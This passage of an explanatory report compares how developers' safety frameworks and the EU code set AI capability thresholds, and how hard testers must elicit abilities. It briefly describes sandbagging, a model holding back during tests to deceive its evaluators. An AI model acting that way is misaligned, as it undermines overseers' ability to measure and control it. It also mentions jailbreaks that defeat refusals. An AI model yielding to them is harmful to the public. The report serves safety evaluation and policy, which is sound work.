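# Worst-case elicitation and typical use in AI risk thresholds

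## What is a capability threshold, and whose use of a model can it describe?

A capability threshold is a specified level of dangerous ability at which an AI developer, or a law, requires stronger safeguards on a model. Companies began using these thresholds in September 2023. METR, a research group that evaluates models, compared developers' safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). It found that twelve developers of large general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude, had published policies by December 2025, and that nine of the twelve policies contained capability thresholds. The thresholds mostly concern biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.

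Many of these thresholds describe what people could do with a model. One in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a chemical or biological weapon with catastrophic potential. But what a person gets from a model depends on that person's skill, tools, money and patience. So a threshold can refer to the most that anyone could get from the model, what a plausible attacker could get, or what ordinary users do get. The same model may cross the threshold on one reading and fall well short of it on another.

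### What crossing a threshold sets in motion

Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry association of AI developers, compares four kinds of threshold a developer could set. A compute threshold is based on the amount of computation used in training, which is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger. A risk threshold limits the estimated likelihood and severity of harm, much as aviation regulators limit the chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. It is the most direct of the four, but AI has no comparable record of past failures from which to estimate the odds. An outcome threshold is based on whether a model would uniquely enable some route to a specified disaster. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a model may pose unacceptable risk "absent mitigation measures". Capability thresholds became the most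 common type because testers can measure ability more easily than risk, and ability is a better guide to danger than computation is, though the Forum still calls ability an indirect proxy for risk.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels, High and Critical, in each field it tracks. Before OpenAI releases a model that has reached High, it must have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm, defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Critical requires safeguards during development as well, and OpenAI commits to halting further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet that standard. In September 2026, Astra became the first model that OpenAI classified as Critical. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model can find new vulnerabilities in a wide range of hardened systems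 and turn them into working attacks on its own, "with the right tools and access". That phrase leaves open whose tools and whose access. The 2025 framework may change, since *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that a revision was under way.

### Why developers test ability apart from residual risk

Safeguards include refusals, classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers), monitoring, access rules and security against theft. Residual risk is the danger that remains despite these safeguards. Developers usually assess a model's ability first, without safeguards, and then the residual risk. OpenAI covers ability in a Capabilities Report and residual risk in a Safeguards Report. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes Risk Reports that estimate the risk remaining after mitigations.

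A single test of the finished product would not show whether a model lacks an ability or refuses to use it. A model that gives no useful answers to a set of virology questions may lack the knowledge, or it may have the knowledge and refuse to share it. A jailbreak (a prompt that gets around refusals) could help an attacker only in the second case. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* notes that even people with few resources can often get past ordinary safety training, either with jailbreaks or by training the model a little further. Developers therefore keep helpful-only models, which are versions that rarely refuse, and run their ability tests on those.

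The separation is also practical because a developer can tighten or loosen safeguards after release without changing the underlying model. A thief who copies the model's parameters gets its abilities without most of the safeguards. With an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone may download, users can remove the refusals. The ability test then comes close to describing the abilities outsiders have.

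### Elicitation, uplift, baseline and threat actor

Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show an ability, by prompting, tools, repeated attempts or further training. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) says that a test score depends on the model, but also on the elicitation procedure, the scoring rule, the assumed threat and how testers sample answers. Changing any of these test conditions can change the score even if the model stays the same. Under-elicitation occurs when testers draw out less ability than the relevant users could. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) therefore treats a developer's capability test as a lower bound on what others might elicit, and argues that developers should publish the test conditions with the result.

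Uplift is how much better someone does with a model than with a stated baseline, such as internet search alone. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, express it as a ratio:

U = (performance of people with the model) ÷ (performance of people without it)

If 10% of participants complete a task with a search engine and 40% complete it with the model, U is 4. If nobody can complete the task without the model, the denominator is zero and U has no finite value. Vaccaro and colleagues think this case needs the closest scrutiny, because the model has enabled people to do something they couldn't do before. They also want every experiment to include a third condition, in which the model works alone, so that researchers can tell whether a person collaborated with the model or just passed on its answer.

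This ratio depends heavily on the baseline. If 32% of participants could already complete the task with last year's model, the same 40% gives a U of only 1.25. A developer that always compares a new model with its predecessors could therefore report small uplift every year while the total rose steeply. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) warns against this drift. A baseline with a fixed date prevents it. OpenAI measures help to novices against the tools of 2021, and Anthropic, for novel weapons, gives a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as an example of a baseline.

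The threat actor is the person or group assumed to attempt the harm. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes threat actors by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Intent matters too, since a skilled person with no wish to do harm is not a threat. A label such as "well-resourced" gives testers little to work from without this detail. A threat model describes the actor, the harm and the steps that lead to it.

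### One model, three scores

A capability threshold can refer to what a model does under any of three conditions. In maximal elicitation, testers try to find the most a model can do, regardless of who could achieve it. In adversary-matched elicitation, testers have the skill, money, time and access that a specified attacker would have. Typical use is what ordinary users get from the model as the developer normally offers it.

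Typical use and worst-case elicitation of the same model can give very different results. Drafting school timetables is a harmless example, where a timetable counts as solved if no teacher or room has two classes at once. A school secretary types a plain request and gives up after two attempts. A freelance programmer with a free weekend and a small budget writes a better prompt, adds a script that counts clashes, and makes five attempts. A specialist team trains the model further on solved timetables and makes a hundred attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The figures below are invented.

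| Reference | Who and how | Success per attempt | Attempts | Chance of a solved timetable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical use | Secretary, plain request | 5% | 2 | 10% |
| Adversary-matched elicitation | Programmer with a weekend and a checking script | 20% | 5 | 67% |
| Maximal elicitation | Specialist team, further training | 40% | 100 | practically 100% |

The programmer here represents the attacker, the user whose resources the tester has fixed in advance. If a threshold were "can solve a school timetable at least half the time", the model would cross it in the second and third rows but not in the first.

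Repeated attempts account for a surprisingly large share of the gap. If the secretary made the same plain request a hundred times, the probability of getting at least one good timetable would be above 99%. The number of attempts an evaluation allows therefore matters, and Zhang asks whether five or a hundred better reflects the time and money an actor can sustain. However, repetition helps only people who can recognise a success. A script can check a timetable in a second, whereas checking a laboratory protocol may take weeks at the bench, so a hundred drafts are of little use to someone who can try only three.

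The Frontier Model Forum's term "maximal capability evaluations" can mislead. It refers to tests that simulate particular adversaries, with the effort set by what those adversaries could realistically achieve, which is adversary-matched elicitation in the terms above. Such elicitation is maximal only when the assumed adversary is about as capable as the best team anyone could assemble.

### The actor in the threshold and the effort in the test

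A capability threshold should specify whose success with the model would count as crossing it. How hard testers work to get the model to succeed is a separate decision, but discussions often merge the two. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* criticizes company thresholds for frequently leaving unclear whether they concern the model's raw ability or its ability in the hands of a novice or an expert. A developer can write a threshold about novices and test it with specialists who write expert prompts, build a scaffold (software that gives the model tools, memory and repeated steps) and allow many attempts. The value of the result then depends on whether the specialists succeed or fail.

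If the model fails under expert prompting, a novice using the same model with weaker prompts and fewer attempts would probably not get those answers either. Expert prompting is therefore a reasonable way to rule out that a model has reached a threshold, with some reservations. The tasks have to be the ones that hold novices back, and the Frontier Model Forum concedes that a model may fail a chosen task and still help in ways nobody tested. A model working alone may also fail where a person working with it would succeed, because the person can correct a partly right answer.

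How informative a failed search is also depends on how accurate the search was. If a procedure reports an ability 90% of the time when it is present and 10% of the time when it is absent, a null result is nine times as likely from a model without the ability as from a model with it (0.9 ÷ 0.1). If the procedure reported the ability equally often in both cases, a null result would provide no evidence about whether the model has the ability. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* points out that testers need a reference model already known to have the ability to learn how often the procedure detects it when it is present.

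If the model passes, the ability exists and that amount of effort is enough to elicit it, but the result doesn't show whether a novice could do the same. The novice may not know what to ask, may not notice a wrong answer, and may be unable to carry out a correct one. Finding out requires watching novices attempt the task with and without the model. The developer can act before then, and the Frontier Model Forum describes adding safeguards as a precaution once a model has passed every identified bottleneck. That can be a sensible decision, but it should not be recorded as a finding that novices can now do the task. However, an expert can put the prompts and the scaffold into a tool that novices download, which lets them benefit from the expert's effort.

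The opposite mismatch is worse, because if a threshold concerns an expert team and the testers use plain prompts, the model's failure is almost no evidence of what the team could do with it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) therefore grades developers on whether they show that their elicitation matches the effort of potential threat actors. It gives one framework half marks for promising intensive elicitation without showing that it would be enough.

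### From ability to harm

Even a well-matched test, run without safeguards, is not by itself a forecast of harm. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, write the expected yearly harm from one type of attack as a product:

expected harm = N × P × h

Here N is the number of attempts in a year, P the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h the harm from each success. The contribution of AI is the difference between this product with AI and without it, summed over the types of attack. They then scale the result by how the developer releases the model: a public service is set at 1, vetted access lower, and open weights possibly higher. They acknowledge that their parameter values are illustrative guesses, but the structure still shows how much a capability score leaves out. The score bears mainly on P and doesn't include how many people would try or how many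 of them the safeguards would stop.

The test does not settle P either. When every stage of an attack must succeed, the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. An attacker with a 50% chance at each of three stages and a 2% chance at the fourth, obtaining a scarce material, has an overall chance of 0.25%. A model that raises the first three chances to 90% increases the total to about 1.5%, nearly six times as much, although 98% of the attempts that reach the fourth stage still fail there. With a hundred attempts a year, successes would rise from an average of one every four years to more than one a year. Whether this is alarming depends on N and h, which the test did not measure.

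CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an explainer from a Washington think tank, illustrates this with a ladder. Each actor stands on the ladder below a gate, which marks the point at which some harm becomes feasible. The actor's expertise, money, materials and staff are rungs already in place, and a model adds some of the missing ones. For example, it can explain how to enrich uranium but cannot supply centrifuges. A novice may gain many rungs and still be far from the gate, while a state laboratory may have needed only the one rung that the model provides.

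A test without safeguards overstates the danger where refusals and monitoring work, or where physical barriers stop attackers. Trials with human participants can also overstate it because, as the Frontier Model Forum observes, organisers give people a clear goal, a laboratory and materials that a real attacker would have to find. A test can understate the danger if better prompting methods appear after release or if attackers combine several models with different strengths. The Forum reports no settled method for converting such results into a quantity of risk.

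Some thresholds leave this conversion to whoever applies them, and others include it. Anterola and colleagues point out that OpenAI's High level for cyberattacks describes what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's threshold requires additional expected harm at severe scale, so the same ability can meet the first but not the second.

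## Which users and how much effort do developers' frameworks assume?

Most frameworks describe two kinds of user, someone with some scientific training and few resources for known biological and chemical weapons, and an expert or a well-funded team for new ones. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft all promise tests that draw out more from a model than an ordinary user would, but none commits to a budget, a length of time or a number of attempts.

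The table covers biological and chemical weapons, where developers describe the user most fully. It uses the 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* and Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*. Companies revise these documents often.

| Developer and threshold | User named | Compared with | Elicitation promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Novice with a basic relevant technical background | Unlimited use of the tools of 2021 | Highest settings, almost no refusals, best available scaffolds |
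| OpenAI, Critical | Expert, or nobody if the model works alone | No baseline in the threshold itself | As for High |
| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | People with basic technical backgrounds | Not stated | "Significant effort" |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | Well-resourced team that lacks a world-leading specialist | For example, the best AI models of 2023 | "Significant effort" |
| Google DeepMind | Actors with low to medium resources | No year given | Scaffolds and other additions that people are likely to build |
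| Meta | Low- and moderate-skilled actors for some weapons, high-skilled actors for others | Whether the model uniquely enables the attack | Tools and scaffolds that a particular threat actor might use |
| Microsoft | An actor seeking such a weapon | Tools and information now available, including open-weight models | Further training, scaffolds and tools, scaled to threat actors' resources |

### OpenAI's novice and OpenAI's expert

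A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for biology when it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" (help they would not otherwise have had) that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. A novice here is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, such as someone who took laboratory courses at university. The threshold does not concern the general public, so someone who has never worked in a laboratory probably would not count.

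A model can reach Critical in two ways. The first is to enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, comparable to a new agent in the US Centers for Disease Control's most dangerous class, whose agents spread easily and cause high mortality. The second is to complete the full engineering or synthesis of a regulated or new biological threat without human intervention when connected to laboratory tools, in which case the user's skill hardly matters.

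The High and Critical thresholds differ in the skill of the user and the novelty of the weapon. Neither describes an expert whom the model helps to make a known weapon. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document with the same title as Microsoft's, repeats the two thresholds as Tiers 2 and 3. Its lowest tier, Tier 1, includes models that give experts minor uplift or lower barriers for them.

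There is a case for leaving this combination out. An expert may already be able to make known agents, so a model adds little, whereas a model that helps novices increases the number of people who can make them. OpenAI describes the danger at High as more likely and more frequent attacks by non-state actors using known threats. But a model that saves an expert a year of work could also make an attack more likely. A model that helped experts that much would probably also help novices enough to reach the High threshold, though the wording doesn't guarantee it.

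OpenAI's framework doesn't specify a user for cyberattacks. A model reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations. It could do so by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and use of vulnerabilities that matter in real operations. A model reaches Critical if, given tools, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human intervention. It also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. Critical therefore mostly describes what the model can do by itself. In OpenAI's companion framework, the level that corresponds to High requires the model to give substantial uplift to "small organizations". Such a group could have servers, some staff and months to work on an attack,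 which a lone novice may not.

### The high end of expected elicitation

OpenAI wants its tests to approximate the full ability that the adversary in its threat model could extract. To approximate the "high end of expected elicitation by threat actors", its testers use the system's most capable settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses, and the best scaffolds available at the time.

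This is adversary-matched elicitation aimed at the upper end of the range, above the average attacker but below the best team anyone could imagine. The instructions to testers are less consistent, because "best presently-available scaffolds" describes the state of the art rather than what a particular attacker would have. An expert adversary may have scaffolds close to the state of the art, but the novice in the High threshold would have much weaker ones unless someone published a state-of-the-art scaffold.

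The mismatch makes the test cautious, since a pass does not show that a novice could succeed. OpenAI accepts this in the companion framework, writing that passing some evaluations does not establish that a model has reached a threshold. It adds that it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. In such cases OpenAI applies a stricter standard than the written High threshold, which a model reaches if it gives novices meaningful help. It treats the model as High unless it can show that the model does not give that help.

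How far testers go also depends on the access attackers will have. If OpenAI plans to release a model's parameters, the tests should include fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples), because outsiders could do the same. Most attackers can't fine-tune a model that OpenAI keeps on its own servers, but OpenAI lists opening fine-tuning to customers among the changes that can call for a new assessment. This reasoning assumes the parameters stay secure, since a thief could fine-tune a stolen copy. OpenAI addresses that risk through security requirements.

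### Why one test gives only a lower bound

Even a high-effort test goes out of date, because people keep improving scaffolds and prompting methods after a model's release. OpenAI therefore regards any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in use and misuse. Suppose a model completes 30% of a set of tasks in spring, and the same model completes 50% in autumn with a better scaffold. If the threshold is 40%, the spring test correctly records a score below it, but the model exceeds it by autumn. OpenAI says it monitors new elicitation techniques and reassesses its evaluations as needed, but it sets no schedule for this.

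A model could also hold back during a test, which researchers call sandbagging, and better scaffolds would not necessarily fix that. OpenAI lists sandbagging as a subject for research and proposes either finding an elicitation method that overcomes it or assuming a conservative upper bound on what the model would have scored without sandbagging.

The lower bound matters most for models that do not appear to have crossed a threshold. OpenAI first runs automated tests, each with a preset score that indicates a possible crossing. For biology, the tests cover five stages of making a weapon: forming the idea, acquiring the agent, multiplying it, formulating it and releasing it. If the scores stay below the preset levels, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, may conclude that the model has not reached the High threshold and recommend no further action. The group can also ask for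 a "deep dive", which can include work with human experts or laboratory studies, but it does not have to. A negative finding can therefore rest entirely on how well the automated tests drew out the model's ability.

### Has OpenAI published its rewrite?

OpenAI does not seem to have published its rewritten Preparedness Framework yet. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said the company would "evolve" the framework to cover safeguards across training and deployment. It described changes to monitoring, alignment and the security of research systems, but did not propose a different novice, expert or baseline. Constantin reported that most of the existing framework dates from December 2023 and that OpenAI thought it no longer fitted the systems it was building.

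OpenAI continued to use the April 2025 thresholds through the autumn. On 1 September, it applied the existing two-part Critical definition for cyberattacks to its Astra model. The benchmark results it published with that decision came from the version of Astra available through Daybreak Blue, a trusted access programme for defenders, not from the default product. According to OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, the company was still working on a framework to codify safety documentation for training runs. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, still lists its biology tests under the headings High and Critical.

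### Anthropic's science graduate and well-resourced team

Anthropic also has a lower and a higher threshold for biological and chemical weapons. The lower one concerns known weapons and people with basic technical backgrounds, much like OpenAI's novices. The worry about these users is partly about how many of them there are. When Anthropic revised its security rules in May 2025, it said the threat models behind its chemical and biological threshold at the time involved large numbers of users with access to an unguarded model. It thought they were more likely to get that access through a universal jailbreak, which defeats a model's refusals across many requests, than through theft.

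The higher threshold concerns new weapons that could cause as much harm as COVID-19 or more. A model crosses it if a well-resourced team could use the model to design and deploy such a weapon from start to finish, when the team would otherwise have to recruit one of a small number of world-leading specialists. Anthropic suggests there may be hundreds of these specialists. Its example of a well-resourced team has millions of dollars and support from recent PhD graduates of top international programmes.

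A footnote in Anthropic's policy restricts the threshold to "the sorts of teams that would be realistic for real-world threat actors". This excludes a hypothetical team of the world's best weapons scientists, even if that team could get more from the model than anyone else. The footnote is the policy's clearest choice of an adversary-matched reference, but Anthropic does not say there how it decides which teams are realistic. One analyst might find a group with $5 million and two recent doctorates far-fetched and another might find it likely, and they would test the same model differently.

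OpenAI's Critical threshold and Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons sound alike but assume users with different levels of expertise. OpenAI's describes a model that enables someone who is already an expert to make something new. Anthropic's assumes a team with money and trained staff but no world-leading specialist, and the model takes the specialist's place. A model that allowed a leading specialist to finish a weapon that had been out of reach would meet OpenAI's wording, but not Anthropic's if the team still needed that specialist.

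Anthropic's table of thresholds has no row for cyberattacks. Its other two rows cover sabotage by misaligned AI systems and the automation of research, so neither depends on the skill of a malicious user.

Anthropic recommends stricter safeguards as the assumed user becomes more capable. At the lower threshold, a developer should make a strong case that individuals and relatively small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. At the higher threshold, even well-resourced and well-staffed attackers should be unlikely to jailbreak the model reliably or to cause a catastrophe with a stolen copy. These recommendations are for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them unconditionally on its own. For the higher threshold, Anthropic itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as those for the lower one to a wider range of uses.

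### How version 3.3 changed the novel-weapons threshold

Anthropic has described the more capable user in three ways in fourteen months. In March 2025 it added a threshold for models that could substantially help "moderately resourced state programs". In version 3.0 of the policy, published in February 2026, it replaced state programs with teams. It rewrote the threshold again in version 3.3 that May and kept that wording in July.

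| | Anthropic, version 3.0 (February 2026) | Anthropic, since version 3.3 (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Who uses the model | Threat actors, for example moderately resourced teams backed by experts | A well-resourced team that lacks a world-leading specialist |
| What the model contributes | Significant help | A functional substitute for the specialist |
| Potential harm | Far beyond COVID-19 | Comparable to or worse than COVID-19 |
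| Baseline | Not stated | For example, a world with only the best AI models of 2023 |

Anthropic (2026) said it made the change to "better track the threat model of concern". The threshold is now easier to cross in one respect, because a weapon no longer has to be far worse than COVID-19. It is harder to cross in another, because the model must replace a scarce expert, not just give significant help. Under the February wording, Anthropic could have counted a model that halves the time an expert-backed team spends on reading and planning, provided the weapon was dangerous enough. That model would not count under the May wording, because the team still relies on its expert. A model that could replace the specialist on a weapon about as harmful as COVID-19 would cross the May threshold but not the February one.

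The newer wording is also more precise about what the tester has to show. "Significantly help" doesn't specify how much help is enough. To show that a model can replace a specialist, the tester has to show that a team with the model can do what it could otherwise do only with the specialist. That is still very hard to measure, since no one can run a trial in which teams develop new weapons.

### How Anthropic's promise on elicitation changed

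Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, set the compute for elicitation at 1% of the compute used to train the model. An outsider with access to the company's accounts could have checked this, but the figure was unrelated to what an attacker might spend. If the compute to train a model cost $100 million, 1% would be $1 million, which is far more than a student could afford and perhaps much less than a government would pay.

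In October 2024 Anthropic replaced this rule with a general requirement to match the expected efforts of potential adversaries, having found that specific methods can become outdated as research advances. The new requirement was more relevant, but no one could check whether Anthropic met it unless Anthropic also stated what efforts it expected. Version 3.4 of the policy is looser still. In it, Anthropic promises "significant effort" to investigate the case for risk, for example through capability evaluations, but no longer makes a general commitment to match adversaries' efforts.

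Anthropic has moved part of its commitment from its policy to the Risk Reports written under it. The company says it cannot yet specify in advance which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold, so the reports must instead set out the threat models, the evaluations and their results. This lets Anthropic use a better method as soon as one exists, but readers can judge the elicitation only afterwards, and only if the report describes it in enough detail.

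In a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic found that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as best-of-N, in which testers keep the best of several attempts, and chain-of-thought prompting, in which they ask the model to reason step by step. Neither technique requires much skill or money, so an amateur could have used them. Anthropic thought the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low and began to track such gaps. It also extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six, partly to avoid rushed elicitation.

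### Microsoft ties test resources to the attacker's

Microsoft's framework is the one that connects the resources used in testing with those of the attacker. In the 2025 text, Microsoft calls for concerted efforts at elicitation. Testers may train the model further on the ability in question, optimise prompts, combine several copies of the model or connect it to whichever tools improve its performance most. Microsoft says the resources applied to elicitation should be extrapolated to those available to the actors in the relevant threat model.

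Extrapolation lets a tester use fewer resources than an attacker would. A team could measure success after one, ten and a hundred attempts, then use the trend to estimate success after ten thousand. However, Microsoft does not specify how to extrapolate or what resources its threat actors have. The estimate can also be wrong if the model suddenly becomes able to complete a step that had blocked all later steps.

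Meta's 2025 framework comes close to the same idea. It says that testers should account for the tools and scaffolding a particular threat actor might use when they prepare the model. They may also consider costs and other barriers, such as limited access to computing power, restricted materials or laboratories. Meta defines its thresholds by catastrophic outcomes and asks whether a model would uniquely enable a scenario that leads to one. These outcomes include high-skilled actors obtaining biological weapons equivalent to known ones, and OpenAI's two biology thresholds leave out this combination of high skill and known weapons.

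Google DeepMind describes its actors by their resources. Its biology threshold refers to uplift for low- to medium-resourced actors, in reference scenarios, that results in additional expected harm at severe scale, so much of its meaning depends on those scenarios. Under its framework, the company aims to equip the model with scaffolding and other additions so that tests cover the systems people are likely to build with it. This standard is based on foreseeable development in general rather than on attackers specifically, so the tests could miss a system that attackers had strong reasons to build but legitimate developers had no use for.

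### A fixed baseline or a moving one

OpenAI's comparison with the tools of 2021 uses a baseline that stays fixed as newer tools appear. OpenAI applies the same idea when it decides which dangers to track. It tracks a harm only if the same threat actor could not have caused it, at the same scale or cost, with existing tools and without advanced AI. For AI research, it instead compares the model with what its own researchers could do in 2024 and with the pace of progress that year.

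Microsoft's framework considers what a model adds to the tools and information currently available, including open-weight models. If another company releases a capable open-weight model, a model assessed afterward adds less and may look safer, although its abilities are the same. The practical justification is that restricting one model does little good if attackers can download an equivalent. The drawback is the drift described earlier, because every developer can make the same argument about other developers' models.

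OpenAI considers other companies' models when it chooses safeguards, but not when it measures a model's ability. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements. It must first confirm this rigorously and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Because the two decisions are separate, the safeguards required at High could become weaker while a model is still recorded as above the High threshold.

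A fixed baseline becomes harder to use in experiments over time. To compare people who have a new model with people who have only the tools of 2021, researchers must keep the control group from using AI, including AI answers in search results. Participants may also have learned biology from a chatbot before the study began. The control group would then do better than a real one from 2021, and the study would underestimate the uplift. Anthropic's example of a 2023 baseline would allow the control group to use AI models from that year, but it applies only to novel weapons. For people with basic technical backgrounds, Anthropic gives no date or set of tools, so it is unclear what baseline to use when judging whether a model can "significantly help" them.

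### Budgets, time and attempts

METR lists full elicitation among the common elements of company policies and describes it as an intention not to underestimate a model's abilities. The December 2025 study mentioned earlier scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in safety-critical industries, including whether developers match their elicitation to attackers' effort. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 35%. The study grades only the written frameworks, so its scores may not reflect how thoroughly companies test.

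The missing details can determine a test's result. Suppose, for illustration, that a model solves a dangerous task once in a thousand attempts, and that each attempt costs $50, including checking the answer. A tester who makes 100 attempts has about a 10% chance of seeing a success. A team of attackers with $2 million could afford 40,000 attempts and would almost certainly succeed. Both could claim to have used the best available scaffold. The tester's work would also count as "significant effort", and nothing in the policy would show that it fell short of the attackers' effort.

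The nearest thing to a budget in Anthropic's weapons thresholds is the description of an attacking team with "millions of dollars". The thresholds don't give a budget for testing the model, or specify how much of the team's money would go on using it. A team making a biological weapon might spend most of its money on laboratory work, and could then check only a few of the model's suggestions. In a cyberattack, software can often test each attempt, so the same sum would pay for checking many more.

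The frameworks also don't specify how long the attacker would work. OpenAI's chapter on measuring capabilities names the settings and scaffolds to use, but not how long testers should spend. A real group might work with a model for a year, learning which questions it answers well and switching to newer scaffolds as they appear. OpenAI reassesses its tests, which partly accounts for new scaffolds but not for the group's growing skill with the model.

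Developers use figures in their thresholds for AI research. A model crosses Anthropic's automation threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers for at most five times what they cost. OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement includes producing a generation's worth of model progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. Companies know what their own researchers cost and how long their work takes, but they know much less about the budgets and patience of people who might use a model in an attack. Any figure for attackers would therefore be an estimate, but publishing it would still let outsiders compare it with the testers' effort.

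## What do laws and official guidance require?

Developers that sign the EU's code of practice commit to testing a model at least as hard as the people who might misuse it would. California and New York set no standard for testing but require large developers to publish their own thresholds and keep to them. None of the three specifies the attacker's skill or budget, so how hard a model is tested still depends a lot on which threat actor the developer chooses.

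### The legal standing of the EU Code

The EU's AI Act obliges providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks specific to abilities at the frontier. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out one way to meet that obligation in its chapter on safety and security. The Code is voluntary, but the Commission and the AI Board have confirmed that it is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Following the Code is not conclusive evidence that a company has met its duties.

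Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI are among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta is not on the Commission's list. A company that does not sign has the same duties under the Act but must show by other means that it meets them.

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. In a statement reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chapter's chairs said they had written it for about 5 to 15 companies. They warned that hundreds of models could pass the computing threshold within a few years, and urged the Commission to also consider thresholds based on capability.

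These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, its AI Office can now demand information, obtain access to a model for its own evaluations, require risk mitigation, fine a provider up to 3% of global annual turnover, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply, according to *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a notice from Malta's data protection regulator, the IDPC.

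The AI Office prefers to start with technical discussions and use its formal powers only when these are not enough. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which the group Pour Demain found the office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The office needs staff with technical skills to dispute whether a developer's elicitation was good enough.

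### Whose effort must testers match?

The Code deals with elicitation in Appendix 3.2. Signatories must use at least state-of-the-art techniques that minimise under-elicitation and the risk that a model deceives its testers, for example by sandbagging. The listed methods include giving the model more computation per answer, adjusting rate limits, adding scaffolds and tools, training the model further and improving the prompts. Testers must also do at least two specific things:

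- match the elicitation abilities of the misuse actors in the relevant risk scenario;
- match the context in which people are expected to use the model, such as its scaffold and tools.

Matching misuse actors is adversary-matched elicitation, but testers must also meet the state-of-the-art requirement. If a developer's scenario concerns a biology graduate with an ordinary account, a tester could match that graduate's prompting in an afternoon but would still have to use the best techniques known. Samwald and colleagues define the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond best practice. The result should come fairly close to maximal elicitation but need not reach it, because the Code defines elicitation to cover only abilities that someone "can likely" attain.

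The developer writes the scenarios, so it decides which misuse actors are relevant. The Code requires an appropriate number of scenarios in appropriate detail for each risk, but does not list misuse actors. It names four risks that every signatory must examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; large cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over a model.

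The Code's description of the weapons risk somewhat limits which scenarios a developer can choose. It includes lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors and increasing the impact they could achieve. Lower barriers matter mostly for novices, but people who already have the skills could also achieve greater impact. A developer that wrote scenarios only about novices would therefore struggle to show that it had covered the whole risk. The Code also says that a few actors may cause disproportionate harm, and lists this as a characteristic that can contribute to systemic risk.

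The Code defines the attackers who might steal a model in detail, but it has no similar definition of the people whose elicitation testers must match. A signatory's security must protect unreleased model parameters against, among others, "non-state external threats". The Code defines these as groups roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation, with major infrastructure for cyberattacks but no existing access to the company. A similar definition for elicitation would let the AI Office ask whether a test had come close to a €1 million effort, instead of whether the developer's idea of an attacker was reasonable.

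### Expected use and typical use

The requirement to match expected use concerns the software around a model rather than the skill of its users. If a developer plans to build its model into a coding assistant that can run programs, testers need to give the model equivalent tools. They must also consider integrations that are only under discussion, and integrations that other companies use with similar models if the developer knows of them and cannot rule out similar use of its own.

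A specialist could satisfy this rule by writing expert prompts inside the coding assistant. The score would then describe the product at its best, and an ordinary customer might get far less from it. The Code does not require testers to measure typical use. Signatories can still bring evidence of typical use into the assessment after release, when they monitor the model's abilities and effects. For example, they can collect feedback from users and watch public forums and software repositories for patterns of use. They also consider the number of users as a possible source of risk.

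### Time, staff and access for testing

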